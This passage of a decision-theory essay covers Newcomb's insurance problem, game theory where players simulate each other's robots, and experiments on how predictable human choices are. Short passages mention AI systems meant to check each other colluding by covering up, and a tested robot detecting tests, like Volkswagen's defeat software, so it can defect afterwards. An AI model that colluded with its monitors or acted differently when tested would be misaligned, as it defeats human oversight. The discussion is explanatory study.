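Suppose a Participant uses CDT to choose a strategy for both stages at once. Taking both boxes and betting against the forecast always pays $50 more than taking one box and betting on the forecast. Taking one box and betting against the forecast always pays $50 more than taking both boxes and betting on the forecast. The Participant will therefore bet against the forecast and only has to decide how many boxes to take.

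Write p for the Participant's probability that the forecast was one-boxing. With the bet against the forecast, one box is worth $75 for certain and two boxes are worth $200 × p − $25, which is more than $75 if p is above one half. If the Predictor's accuracy is 0.8, the Participant's deliberation goes like this:

1. They lean toward one box, so the Predictor probably forecast one-boxing, and p rises toward 0.8. Two boxes now look worth up to $135, and they switch.
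2. They lean toward two boxes, so p falls toward 0.2. Two boxes now look worth as little as $15, and they switch back.

Each decision undermines itself, as it did for the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo. This doesn't happen in the standard Newcomb problem, because two-boxing still looks $1,000 better to someone who has become sure the opaque box is empty. EDT's advice is also stable in the insurance problem. At an accuracy of 0.8, taking one box and betting on the forecast averages $85, more than any other strategy. However, Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible theory with stable advice can keep Savage's sure-thing principle. Roughly, the principle is that people should prefer an act if they would prefer it whether or not some event happens.

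### The button and the hidden timer

Neal asks how such a Participant could reach a decision if the rules forbid coins and even mental randomization. To end the deliberation, Neal imagines a display that shows 1 or 2, a button that switches between them, and a ten-hour countdown timer. When the timer reaches zero, the number on the display becomes the choice.

If the Participant could see the timer, they might press the button rapidly in the last few seconds, which would leave them too little time to think. Neal therefore hides the countdown and has a bell ring when ten minutes remain. The Participant can keep pressing the button after the bell, but can't judge to within a few seconds when the timer will stop.

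Let q be the Participant's probability of ending up with one box. If they expect the forecast to be right with probability R whichever choice they make, then

p = R × q + (1 − R) × (1 − q)

With R = 0.8 again, at q = 0.7, p is 0.62 and two boxes look worth $99, so the Participant sets the display to 2. The longer it stays there, the lower q becomes. At q = 0.4, p is 0.44 and two boxes look worth only $63, so the Participant presses the button for 1. As a result, q stays close to one half, where both options are worth $75.

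Neal expects this Participant to press the button fairly often and the display to show 1 about half the time. The Participant doesn't know when the timer will stop, so the final choice is like a coin toss to them, even though they never decided to randomize. Neal concludes that forbidding mental randomization in this problem would amount to forbidding CDT.

### Half right or three-quarters right

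If the Predictor can't foresee where the display will stop, it will be right only half the time, just as it would be if the participant chose by tossing a coin. But the problem requires it to be right more than three quarters of the time.

Putting money in the transparent box doesn't remove this conflict. With $40 there, the Participant's two options are worth the same when p is 0.3. If the Predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.3, independently of the choice, it can be right at most 70% of the time, even about someone who always takes both boxes. An accuracy above 0.75 would require more than $50 in the transparent box. With that much there, CDT recommends taking both boxes, so the reversals stop and the problem is no longer very interesting.

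The Predictor could still have a good record overall. If 30% of Participants keep reversing, and the Predictor is right about half of them and 95% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is 81.5%. But the people who keep reversing know how they are deliberating, so they shouldn't expect the 81.5% to apply to them. This violates Neal's condition (k) for the people whose theory Ahmed meant the problem to test.

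Neal concludes that no ordinary method could create a real Newcomb insurance problem. In Neal's view, sorting people into types could work for the standard problem, but in the insurance problem the Predictor would have to foresee exactly when a Participant presses the button. Those times might depend on stray thoughts about dinner or on an uncomfortable chair. Neal thinks only a detailed simulation of the whole person could capture such influences, even to reach an accuracy of only 0.8.

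### Simulating the reversals

CDT's advice becomes steadier with a detailed simulation, because the Participant may be the simulation. Suppose the Participant expects the other copy to take one box and bet on the forecast. Under CDT, doing the same is worth $125, compared with $100 for taking one box and betting against the forecast, and $50 for taking both boxes and betting against it. The Participant therefore has no reason to switch, and EDT recommends the same strategy.

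This calculation assumes that the real and simulated Participants nearly always agree. Neal questions whether a simulation could be that accurate when the Participant is liable to keep changing their mind, since even a tiny inaccuracy might grow.

Suppose a Participant presses the button every five seconds and the simulated copy runs 1% too fast. After 500 seconds the copy is one press ahead, so its display shows the opposite number. The same error would make no difference for somebody who had settled on one box.

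In this example the error grows at a steady rate, and a better simulation would help a lot. It would help much less if each press affected the Participant's later thoughts in a way that made errors double every minute. Making the initial error ten times smaller would then keep the simulation accurate for only another 3.3 minutes.

Neal also wonders whether a simulation that could follow every reversal would be a conscious being separate from the Participant. If it weren't, then in a sense the prediction wouldn't come before the choice.

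### Random without any chance in the brain

None of this requires chance events in the Participant's brain. If someone could restore the Participant and the room to exactly the same state, the same button presses might follow every time. The uncertainty would then come from ignorance, although removing it might take a far more precise scan than a Predictor could make.

The Participant cannot foresee the result either. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz treats indecision as a mental state that leads to an act through a process that is a matter of chance, at least from the agent's point of view. Replying to a comment on another post, *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz suggests that "some subpersonal process" might select the act.

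A random number can therefore represent the final choice correctly for both the Predictor and the Participant. Where the random number enters the simulation also matters less. In the 100-step deliberation, a constant unknown bias gave very different odds from fresh noise at every step. Here, after enough reversals, a tiny unknown difference in the starting state could split the runs about evenly between one box and two, as a coin toss at the end would.

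If the choice really is unpredictable, the Participant's plan to bet against the forecast also makes sense. The forecast is wrong half the time, so the bet gains $25 on average, and the whole strategy averages $75. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, compares this with a case where the Predictor can foresee how indecision will end. The strategy would then average only $25, because the Participant would always lose the bet. After taking the boxes, a Participant who knew this would want to bet on the forecast instead.

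### Planning for the later bet

Ahmed can reply that sensible Participants never start reversing, because they take their later bet into account. In the second stage, a Participant who trusts an accuracy of 0.8 will bet on the forecast, which gains $5 on average. A Participant who knows this in the first stage has to compare only the two strategies that include that bet. Taking one box is then worth $200 × p − $75, and taking two boxes is worth $25 whatever the forecast.

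If this Participant leans toward one box, p rises toward 0.8 and taking one box looks worth up to $85. If they lean toward two boxes, p falls toward 0.2 and taking one box looks worth as little as −$35. Either way, the initial leaning reinforces itself. A Predictor might learn which way people of a given type tend to lean without simulating anyone. Adding a coin toss to its model of such a Participant would make its forecasts worse.

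Neal doubts that this is stable, since people who reflect on their deliberations will realize that the outcome depends on a first impression they gave little thought. That is a reason to expect some of them to reconsider, but it doesn't show that they would keep changing their minds. Schwarz finds that deliberation in the first stage can also settle at perfect indecision, but favors a version of CDT that picks the best of the stable outcomes. With a nearly perfect Predictor, the best one is to take one box and bet on the forecast, for about $125. Participants who all reasoned this way would be very easy to predict.

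Their choice also supports Ahmed's complaint, since they could have had $50 more by doing the opposite at both stages. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed goes further and argues that CDT is wrong because following it guarantees a loss in some problems with several stages. Schwarz replies that participants in the first stage control only their first choice, and should treat the later bet like another person's act. Two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma can likewise leave each other worse off without either making a mistake.

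Schwarz adds a coin that the Predictor can't foresee, and finds that control over both stages can even be a disadvantage. Participants who choose a complete plan will toss the coin and bet against the forecast, for an average of $75. Those who choose one stage at a time can take one box, bet on the forecast and get $125. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow describes another decision in which CDT seems to treat a single plan differently from a series of choices, and argues that causalists can avoid the conflict with a better account of when one decision is part of a larger one.

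### When people stop deliberating

Ahmed could also say that real people don't keep changing their minds until a timer runs out. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, points out that deliberation may end because people get tired, have other things to do or are interrupted. In Armendt's view, CDT then endorses whichever option looks best at that moment.

People may tire of changing their minds in predictable ways. Suppose the Participants of one type all start out leaning toward taking one box. 80% stop after two changes of mind and take one box, while the rest stop after three and take both. A Predictor with good records could forecast one-boxing for all of them and be right 80% of the time. The records would have to come from people who knew about the bet. Ahmed says the Predictor neither knows nor cares about the second stage, but Neal objects that the bet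 will surely change some people's choices.

Armendt notes that if people adjust their beliefs smoothly, or by less each time, they can settle at the point where the options look equally good instead of swinging back and forth. Anyone who sees that their reasoning will end there can "just pick," though the pick may be less random than it feels. In discussing the standard problem, Neal mentions that an unconscious bias might sway an indifferent Participant, and a Predictor could learn of this bias from other people's choices.

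If the Participants in the example learned that the Predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody like them, taking both boxes and betting against the forecast would look worth $175, and those with enough energy left would start changing their minds again. The Predictor could therefore stay accurate only about people who didn't know their own habits or were too tired to act on that knowledge. Neal's argument is convincing for people who choose a strategy for both stages and never tire of reconsidering it, but nobody has tested how many people would deliberate this way.

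## A robot with its own source of randomness

The owner of a robot can let other people inspect its program, but a person can't show anyone the odds that they will change their mind once more. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study how valuable such an inspection is if the robot can randomize. In their examples, Bob chooses a robot to act for him, and Alice can pay to simulate it before she deals with it. She learns which action the robot will take if she uses pure-strategy simulation, but only the probability of each action if she uses mixed-strategy simulation.

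Which of these Alice can do depends on where the robot gets its random numbers. Most programs compute them from a starting value, called a seed, stored in memory. Anyone who copies the memory can work out the numbers in advance, so uncertainty about the robot's action comes from ignorance. If the robot instead measures quantum noise when it acts, even a perfect copy of its memory gives only probabilities, and the uncertainty comes from chance. If there is a seed but Alice can't read it, she also gets only probabilities, but her uncertainty still comes from ignorance.

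### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose Alice plays rock-paper-scissors against Bob's robot. Bob could own three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, and pick one at random. Or he could send a single robot that uses a private random number generator to play each action a third of the time.

| Bob's method | Alice doesn't simulate | Alice learns the probabilities | Alice learns the action |
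|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of three fixed robots at random | Wins 1/3 of games | Wins every game | Wins every game |
| Sends one robot that randomizes | Wins 1/3 of games | Wins 1/3 of games | Wins every game |

If Alice doesn't simulate, the two methods look the same to her. She gives each action a probability of one third, and she wins, loses and draws equally often. If she learns the probabilities, she might find that a fixed robot plays rock with probability 1, so she plays paper and wins. For the robot that randomizes, she learns only that each action has a probability of one third, which she already believed.

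Alice could also tell the methods apart by playing the same robot twice. A fixed robot always repeats its action, while the robot that randomizes does so a third of the time. But if Bob picks a new robot for every game, Alice can't tell which method he uses from any record of past games.

### Trusting a robot that Alice can predict perfectly

Bob wants to be unpredictable in rock-paper-scissors, but he has more to gain from being predictable in a trust game. In this game, his robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000 for an investment that will make a $40,000 profit. The robot can cooperate by splitting the profit or defect by keeping Alice's money.

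| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts the robot | Alice gains $20,000, Bob gains $20,000 | Alice loses $100,000, Bob gains $100,000 |
| Alice walks out | Nobody gains anything | Nobody gains anything |

Without simulation, Bob does better with a robot that defects whenever Alice trusts it. Alice expects this and walks out, so both get nothing.

Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to learn exactly what the robot will do. She can't simply simulate every time while Bob always cooperates, because she would then save the $2,000 by trusting him blindly, and he would be tempted to defect. But there is an equilibrium in which both of them randomize:

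- Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever the robot would have defected. It is worth exactly $2,000 to her if Bob sends a defecting robot 2% of the time.
- Cooperating always earns Bob $20,000, whereas defecting earns him $100,000 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. He is indifferent if she simulates 80% of the time and trusts blindly otherwise.

Alice then averages $17,600 and Bob $20,000, so both are much better off than without simulation. If the price of simulating fell to $1,000, Bob would defect only 1% of the time, but Alice would still simulate 80% of the time, because her rate depends only on Bob's payoffs.

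Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, prove a general version of this result. If only a lack of trust prevents cooperation, perfect simulation that uses few resources makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players. They assume that the simulator also predicts the result of any randomizing, and that the robot can't tell whether it is being simulated, or at least can't react to it.

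### Learning only the probabilities

Trust collapses if Alice can learn only the robot's probabilities. Suppose Bob is about to send a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time. If Alice simulates this robot, she will still trust it, since she gains $18,800 on average, and Bob will earn a little more. The same reasoning lets him lower the probability of cooperation, p, further. Trusting the robot is worth

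$20,000 × p − $100,000 × (1 − p) = $120,000 × p − $100,000

to Alice. At p = 0.85 this is $2,000, just enough to pay for the simulation. But she has already spent that money by the time she decides, so she will go on trusting the robot until p falls to 100/120, or about 83%. At that point, Bob averages $33,333 and Alice gains nothing from trusting.

Alice can foresee all this. If she simulates, she will be $2,000 poorer and will find a robot that is barely worth trusting or not worth trusting at all. She therefore never simulates. She must then choose between trusting blindly and walking out, as in the original game, and she walks out.

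Participants facing a threshold Predictor in Newcomb's problem used the same trick when they set their probability of one-boxing just above one half. It worked because that Predictor follows a fixed rule. But Alice chooses whether to simulate, and does so only if it benefits her.

Her simulation already gets the probabilities exactly right, so a better scanner wouldn't help her. She could safely deal with a robot that defects 17% of the time if she could foresee which times. Whether the two of them can do business therefore depends on whether her uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance.

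### A safer way to trust

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially. For example, she could register her business somewhere with higher taxes but more secure banks. She and Bob would then gain only $10,000 each if the robot cooperated, but she would lose only $25,000 to Bob if it defected.

Bob can still lower p a little below 1, but now he has to stop sooner. In thousands of dollars, full trust is at least as good for Alice as partial trust if

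20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 10p − 25(1 − p)

which simplifies to 85p ≥ 75, so p must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. (Kovařík and colleagues give 88.3%, but their printed formula works out at 7.5 and seems to be a misprint.) If p were any lower, Alice would switch to partial trust and Bob's average would fall from about $29,400 to $11,800. At 88.2%, Alice averages about $5,900 from trusting the robot, which is more than the simulation costs.

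But if Bob always sent this robot, Alice would already know its probabilities and have no reason to pay for a simulation. The payoffs imply an equilibrium in which Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially. On average, she earns about $3,400 and Bob earns about $17,200.

Someone who never simulates sees only that Bob's robots defect about 19% of the time. About 8 of those 19 percentage points come from Bob's choice of robot, and Alice avoids the resulting losses whenever she simulates. The other 11 come from the random number generator inside the better robot, and she can't avoid those losses through mixed-strategy simulation.

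A partial option helps only if it offers Alice a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust does. If she just lent half as much, she would gain $10,000 or lose $50,000 and still break even at 83% cooperation, so Bob could push her down to zero profit again. The robot also must not be able to tell how far Alice trusts it. Otherwise Bob could program it to defect whenever she trusts partially, and she would be back to choosing between full trust and walking out. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that mixed-strategy simulation can't make both players better off if the robot sees Alice's move before it acts.

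Perfect prediction can also be worse for both players. Suppose Alice and Bob start a business together, and Bob protects the profits with a random four-letter password. There are 456,976 possibilities, and Alice goes to jail if she guesses wrong, so she doesn't try. If she could foresee the password, she would steal the money, so Bob would refuse to work with her. The business would be safe if she could learn only that he chooses at random.

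### Testing a robot several times

In practice, Alice might not be able to learn the robot's next action or the exact probabilities of its actions. She might only be able to run it a few times, with new random numbers each time, like a Predictor who runs several simulations of a Participant. Kovařík and colleagues leave this kind of simulation to future work, but a different trust game shows what it can do.

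*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a player who can keep $3 or send it to a second player. If the first player sends it, the money doubles to $6, and the second player can keep all of it or return $4. Both players submit programs, and the first player's program can run the second player's program before deciding.

Suppose the receiver's program returns the $4 with probability p. If the sender's program runs it once and sends the money only if that run was fair, the receiver averages p × (6 − 4p). This peaks at $2.25 when p = 0.75, so the receiver earns the most by being unfair a quarter of the time. If the sender's program requires two fair runs, the receiver averages p² × (6 − 4p), which is highest at p = 1, so the receiver does best by always being fair.

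The same calculation works for Alice and Bob. If Alice always tests the robot and trusts it only if it cooperates in every test, Bob's best probability of cooperation depends on the number of tests:

| Tests | Bob's best probability of cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 83.3% |
| 3 | 93.8% |
| 4 or more | 100% |

Alice does better with four tests than with exact knowledge of the probabilities. If she knows that a robot cooperates 99% of the time, she won't refuse it, because trusting it is profitable. Under the four-test rule, she refuses it about 4% of the time, which is enough to cancel Bob's gain from its occasional defections.

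The rule works only if Alice sticks to it. She has to leave after a single failed test, even if she suspects that the robot is still a good bet, and she has to keep paying for tests of robots that nearly always pass. A program can make this commitment more easily than a person, because the other player can read the program's code.

The robot must also be unable to tell a test from the real thing. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* gives the example of Volkswagen, which put software in some of its diesel cars to detect emissions tests. It adds that a tested agent must forget whether it has been in a simulation before. A robot that remembered four tests and knew there were never more than four could safely defect the fifth time.

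### Programs that simulate each other

So far only Alice has been able to simulate. If Bob's robot can simulate her too, the simulations may nest forever. In 2019, Oesterheld solved this problem for two programs that can each cooperate or defect. With a small probability, such as 10%, a program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its action. At 10%, two such programs run nine nested simulations on average before one cooperates without simulating, and each program in the chain then copies that cooperation. The random numbers serve only to make the calculation end and don't represent anything the programs are unsure of.

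With three players, each program would have to simulate two others. The simulations would multiply faster than the 10% rule could stop them, so the calculation would finish only about 11% of the time.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below 0.1. If the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, the count is three. The program then simulates all the programs with the first one, two and three numbers removed, so that their counts are two, one and zero. A program with a count of zero acts at once. This resembles a game with several rounds, in which each program can respond to the others' earlier moves. A simulated program's input doesn't show how many numbers have been removed, so the program can't detect that it is in a simulation.

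A shared sequence makes some kinds of cooperation possible that independent sequences don't. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates, numbered 1 to 3, who have 30 gold pieces to divide:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10 pieces.
- If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 pieces and the others get none.
- If two or three defect, the two defectors with the lowest numbers get 14 pieces each and the remaining pirate gets none.
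- If at least two of them hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 pieces, whatever the third does.
- One lawyer alone can't stop a defector.

If pirate 3 defects, the other two can punish him by defecting as well, which leaves him with nothing. But pirates 1 and 2 each get 14 pieces for defecting even if everyone else defects too, so the other two can punish either of them only by hiring lawyers at the same time. With a shared sequence, both punishers see the same earlier rounds, so they can reliably hire lawyers together. A pirate whose program always defects gets 14 pieces in the 10% of cases with no earlier rounds and 9 in the rest, for an average of 9.5, which is less than the 10 from cooperating.

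If each program has its own sequence, pirate 1 can defect with probability 0.75, using a random number that stays the same in every simulated round. Pirates 2 and 3 simulate this program with their own random numbers, so what they see is independent of what pirate 1 really does. Each sees a defection at most 75% of the time, and both do at most 0.75², or 56%, of the time. Even then, pirate 1 averages

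- 0.44 × 14 + 0.56 × 9 = 11.2 pieces when defecting, and
- 0.44 × 10 + 0.56 × 9 = 9.4 pieces when cooperating.

The overall average is about 10.75 pieces, so defecting is profitable. Defecting instead of hiring lawyers doesn't work as a punishment for pirate 1 either, since pirate 1 would still average 10.66.

Each simulation of pirate 1 uses the right probabilities, but the simulated defections don't coincide with the real ones or with each other. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely only on simulating each other can't keep all three pirates cooperating without a shared random sequence. With a shared sequence, the programs can sustain any set of average payoffs that the players could reach together, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. A program might still try to defect using private random numbers, so the others treat any use of these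 as grounds for punishment. Independent sequences are enough if each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from everybody's actions, because it then makes no difference whether two punishments happen together.

Players can create a shared sequence even if nobody gives them one. Each player writes a random sequence into their program, and every program adds the sequences and keeps only the part after the decimal point. If the first numbers are 0.62, 0.35 and 0.81, their sum is 1.78, so the shared sequence begins with 0.78. As long as one player has chosen at random, the result is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the others can't influence it without knowing that player's sequence.

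A real program can't contain an infinite sequence, but it can contain a random seed, and the programs can combine their seeds to generate a long shared sequence. Cooper and colleagues point out that a finite seed allows only finitely many sequences, so there is a highest possible count. A program that reaches it can't be in a simulation and can defect safely. They expect this to matter little if the seeds are long, since finding the highest count would take an enormous amount of computing for a tiny possible gain.

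### Knowing only roughly which program it is

Players may also have only a partial view of each other's programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program its opponent is, instead of the opponent's code. These can range from identifying the opponent exactly to being the same whoever the opponent is, in which case the players are effectively in the ordinary game. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more informative probabilities allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and also led to more cooperation in a model where successful programs spread through a population.

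Duclaux and colleagues don't assume that this cooperation is desirable. They are interested in AI systems meant to check each other. Cooperation between such systems could mean covering up for each other, so a designer might want to limit what the systems can learn.

The programs in their model don't randomize, so all the uncertainty comes from not knowing which program the opponent is. Learning more about the program therefore makes its behavior easier to predict.

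## Experiments that predict people and animals

Researchers can't inspect a person's program, so they estimate from behavior how predictable people are. One method is to ask the same person the same question twice. If the answers differ, either the person was in a different state the second time or chance played a part. Researchers can't tell which, because they can't return a brain to exactly the state it was in. But the method does put an upper limit on the role of chance, because if someone always gives the same answer, there is no variation for chance to explain.

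Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a yes/no question with probability p each time, independently. Two answers then agree with probability

c = p² + (1 − p)²

A Predictor who always forecasts the usual answer is right with probability p, which is higher than c unless p is ½ or 1. At p = 0.8, the person agrees with themselves 68% of the time, but the Predictor is right 80% of the time. So people's agreement with themselves is not the limit on how well others can predict them. If researchers know only the average agreement over many people or questions, the best possible accuracy lies between

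c and ½ + ½√(2c − 1)

The lower figure applies if people are completely settled on some questions and choose at random on the rest, and the higher figure applies if they are equally unsure about every question. Both figures assume that the Predictor knows everything about the person that stays the same between the two occasions and nothing that changes.

### Showing the same cards twice

In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016), Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues used repeats to find out why people make mistakes when they combine uncertain evidence. Participants saw between 2 and 16 cards, at about three per second, and said which of two or three decks the cards came from. Each card showed a tilted pattern. Each deck favored a particular tilt, but its cards varied so much that any single card was weak evidence. Participants did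 clearly worse than an ideal guesser, who would add up the evidence from every card.

Participants might have misjudged the tilts, weighed the evidence badly or slipped when they chose. A slip at the end should add the same amount of variability however many cards there are. In the first experiment, with 22 people in the analysis, the variability grew roughly in proportion to the number of cards. A second experiment, with 17 people, ruled out poor eyesight. Participants could distinguish tilts about 2.4 degrees apart, but eyesight could explain their mistakes only if they couldn't distinguish tilts less than about 21 degrees apart. Drugowitsch and colleagues attribute 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second to the way people weighed and combined the evidence.

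This pattern resembles the simulated deliberation with fresh noise at each of 100 steps, because the variance of independent errors grows in proportion to their number. But a fixed habit of misreading certain tilts would also make the variance grow in proportion, because the cards change from step to step. Drugowitsch and colleagues credit Beck and colleagues (2012) with an explanation of this type, in which people reason well from wrong assumptions about the task. People's errors would then be systematic, and would look like noise only to an observer who didn't know those assumptions.

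The third experiment, with 18 people in the analysis, tested this by secretly showing each sequence of cards again later. Someone with a fixed habit should make the same mistake both times, while someone whose reasoning is noisy will often get the sequence right once and wrong once. For example, suppose a person makes mistakes on 20% of two-deck sequences:

- If every mistake comes from a fixed habit, the two answers always agree.
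- If every mistake comes from noise that affects all sequences equally, they agree 68% of the time.
- If half the mistakes come from each source, they agree about 82% of the time.

The participants' agreement fell between the extremes. Drugowitsch and colleagues estimated that systematic errors accounted for 33% of the shortfall from ideal choices with two decks and 37% with three. They attributed nearly all of the rest to noise in the reasoning itself. Their method counts every stable habit, including ones nobody has thought of.

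The experimenters also showed some sequences in a different order or with the tilts mirrored, which would make no difference to an ideal guesser. Participants were less consistent on these versions because they gave too much weight to the latest cards and to tilts near the vertical or horizontal. A Predictor could learn these habits, which explained 72% of the systematic errors with two decks and 46% with three.

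Drugowitsch and colleagues conclude that the noise limits how predictable human choices can be. This is true for a Predictor who knows only the cards and the person's habits, but it doesn't follow for one who can examine the brain, because the second showing repeated the cards without restoring the person's brain to the same state. The experimenters looked for slow drifts in people's habits and found no sign of any, and they allowed for lapses of attention and the influence of the previous trial. But a detail of the brain that changes from minute to minute would still count as noise in their analysis, even if a good enough scanner could read it. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* adds that answers to the same problem can vary either because of noise inside the person or because the person is too sensitive to particular observations. So chance could account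 for at most two-thirds of these errors, and possibly much less.

The result shows fairly clearly where a Predictor without a scanner should use random numbers. In a task like this one, the simulation should give each simulated person a fixed set of habits and add fresh noise for every card. *Noise in Cognition*, a 2025 review, calls this fresh noise "computational noise" and describes it as noise that can build up as the evidence comes in.

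Noise in reasoning matters less when the evidence is strong. The cards were ambiguous by design, but imperfect reasoning in the first experiment's two-deck task made only about 13% of choices differ from the ideal guesser's. Someone who finds the case for one-boxing overwhelming would probably reach the same conclusion despite some noise.

A foraging animal has to decide when the food in one place has run low enough to leave. Standard theories give a fixed rule for this, but real foragers vary a lot in when they leave. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, attribute this variation to a random element in the choice, using data from rats and from groups of 39 and 29 people. A model with a random element may describe such behavior very well, but it would do so equally well if each departure depended on some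 definite detail that nobody measured.

### Racing a machine that reads the brain

Some researchers have tried to forecast choices from brain activity instead of behavior. A slow electrical signal called the readiness potential builds up in the brain before a voluntary movement. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) trained a computer to detect this signal and had people play a game against it. *Free Will and Neuroscience* explains that players waited about two seconds after a green light came on and could then press a button on the floor with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red stop light came on.

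At first the red light came on at random times. The experimenters used recordings from this stage to train the computer, which then turned on the red light when it detected that a player was about to move. Players could cancel a movement only if the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun.

The red light changed the player's surroundings and revealed the computer's forecast, so these cancellations aren't evidence that the brain works partly by chance. Even a deterministic program can defeat a forecast if it receives the forecast as input and its rule is to do the opposite. Newcomb's Predictor avoids this problem by keeping the forecast secret until the Participant has chosen.

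The computer also had a much easier task than Newcomb's Predictor. It forecast whether and when a person would move, not which of two options they would pick. It used a signal that appears when someone is already preparing to act, whereas the Predictor has to fill the boxes before the Participant starts to deliberate. The signal also doesn't guarantee that the person will move. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* notes that the point of no return probably varies from one movement to the next, and that it may be impossible to tell on a single occasion whether a person has passed it. It therefore advises against using the signal to trigger any critical action, because the person might still change their mind.

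The choices also differed in kind from the Participant's. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, recent experiments suggest that the readiness potential appears before arbitrary choices, such as when to move a finger, but not before more deliberate ones. If so, it would help little in forecasting a choice about a million dollars, though it might help more with a Participant who finds the arguments evenly balanced and picks arbitrarily.

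### Changing an answer on purpose

People may also vary their answers deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested this in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* with 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each question offered a choice between two lotteries that paid in tokens worth five cents each. In one of the harder questions, one lottery paid 38 tokens with probability ¾ and 77 otherwise, while the other was equally likely to pay 16 or 94.

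The students first answered ten questions several times each, with other questions in between and no warning about the repeats. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and this time the experimenters told them so in advance. To remove any advantage from building up a mixed set of lotteries, the experimenters paid for only one round of these choices, which they picked at random. The table shows how many students changed their answer at least once:

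| Type of question | Repeats far apart | Repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One lottery never pays less than the other | 6% | 0% |
| One lottery is clearly better | 3% | 6% |
| Neither lottery is clearly better | 90% | 70% |
| Any question | 90% | 71% |

The 90% figure understates how predictable people were, because it counts anyone who changed their answer to even one of four hard questions. On a typical hard question, about 45% of students changed at least once in three widely spaced answers, compared with the 75% expected if they had all been tossing fair coins. When three answers to a two-way choice aren't all the same, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so across all students about 30% of pairs disagreed and 70% agreed. By the formula above, a Predictor who knew each student's tendencies could have been right between 70% and 82% of the time, even though neither lottery was clearly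 better.

The repeats in a row show that some students varied their answers on purpose. They had little time to forget the question or form a new opinion. The median student spent 7 seconds on a hard question the first time and 2 seconds on each repeat, which is about how long it takes to move the mouse. In a questionnaire, 79% of those who had switched said they did so on purpose, and another 12% said they had changed their minds. One student explained, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". When the experimenters offered to have a computer toss a coin to choose between the lotteries, at a price of one token, 29% of students accepted at least once, mostly on the hard questions.

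Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that a desire to vary one's answers was the main reason for the inconsistency. They found similar behavior in three smaller experiments:

- With stakes ten times as high, 13 of 26 students changed their answer.
- When the choice was between amounts of money at different times, 34% of 47 students did.
- When the choice was about dividing money among three people, 42% of 57 students did.

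Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the main finding with a similar design and found that task difficulty didn't explain it. People in their experiment varied their answers when the most noticeable features favored different lotteries, for example when the lotteries differed in the probabilities of their extreme outcomes.

People can vary their answers on purpose and still be predictable. A student who plans to pick the first lottery, then the second, then the first again will look inconsistent, but anyone who knows the plan can predict every answer. The coin is better evidence that some people want a random result. It also bears more directly on Newcomb's problem, where the Participant chooses only once and so can't vary their answers.

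Players have a stronger reason to be unpredictable when an opponent is trying to predict them. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* studied people playing a competitive fox-and-rabbit game and found that they chose more randomly after losing. The more a player did this, the worse they performed against both simulated and real opponents, probably because they stopped using what they knew about the opponent. But against an opponent who is good at predicting them, random choice is a safe default because it limits their losses.

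Tervo and colleagues (2014) found that rats playing matching pennies chose more randomly when they faced a stronger predictor. If people do the same, the unpredictability of their choices isn't a fixed property of their brains. A Predictor who measured it in ordinary choices could underestimate it in people who think somebody is trying to outguess them. A one-boxer in the standard Newcomb problem wants the Predictor to be right, so the effect should be weaker there.

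### Simulating a thousand real people

Language models now allow a much more direct test of whether anyone can simulate a particular person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, studied 1,052 U.S. adults. An AI interviewer talked to each for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

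To simulate a person, the researchers gave a language model the interview, the person's answers to other questions, or both, and asked it to answer as that person would. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* summarized the original result, which was that simulations based on interviews matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own. Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, and compared them with other methods on 150 survey questions:

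| Method | Answers it got right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Statistical model using other survey answers | 72.6% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
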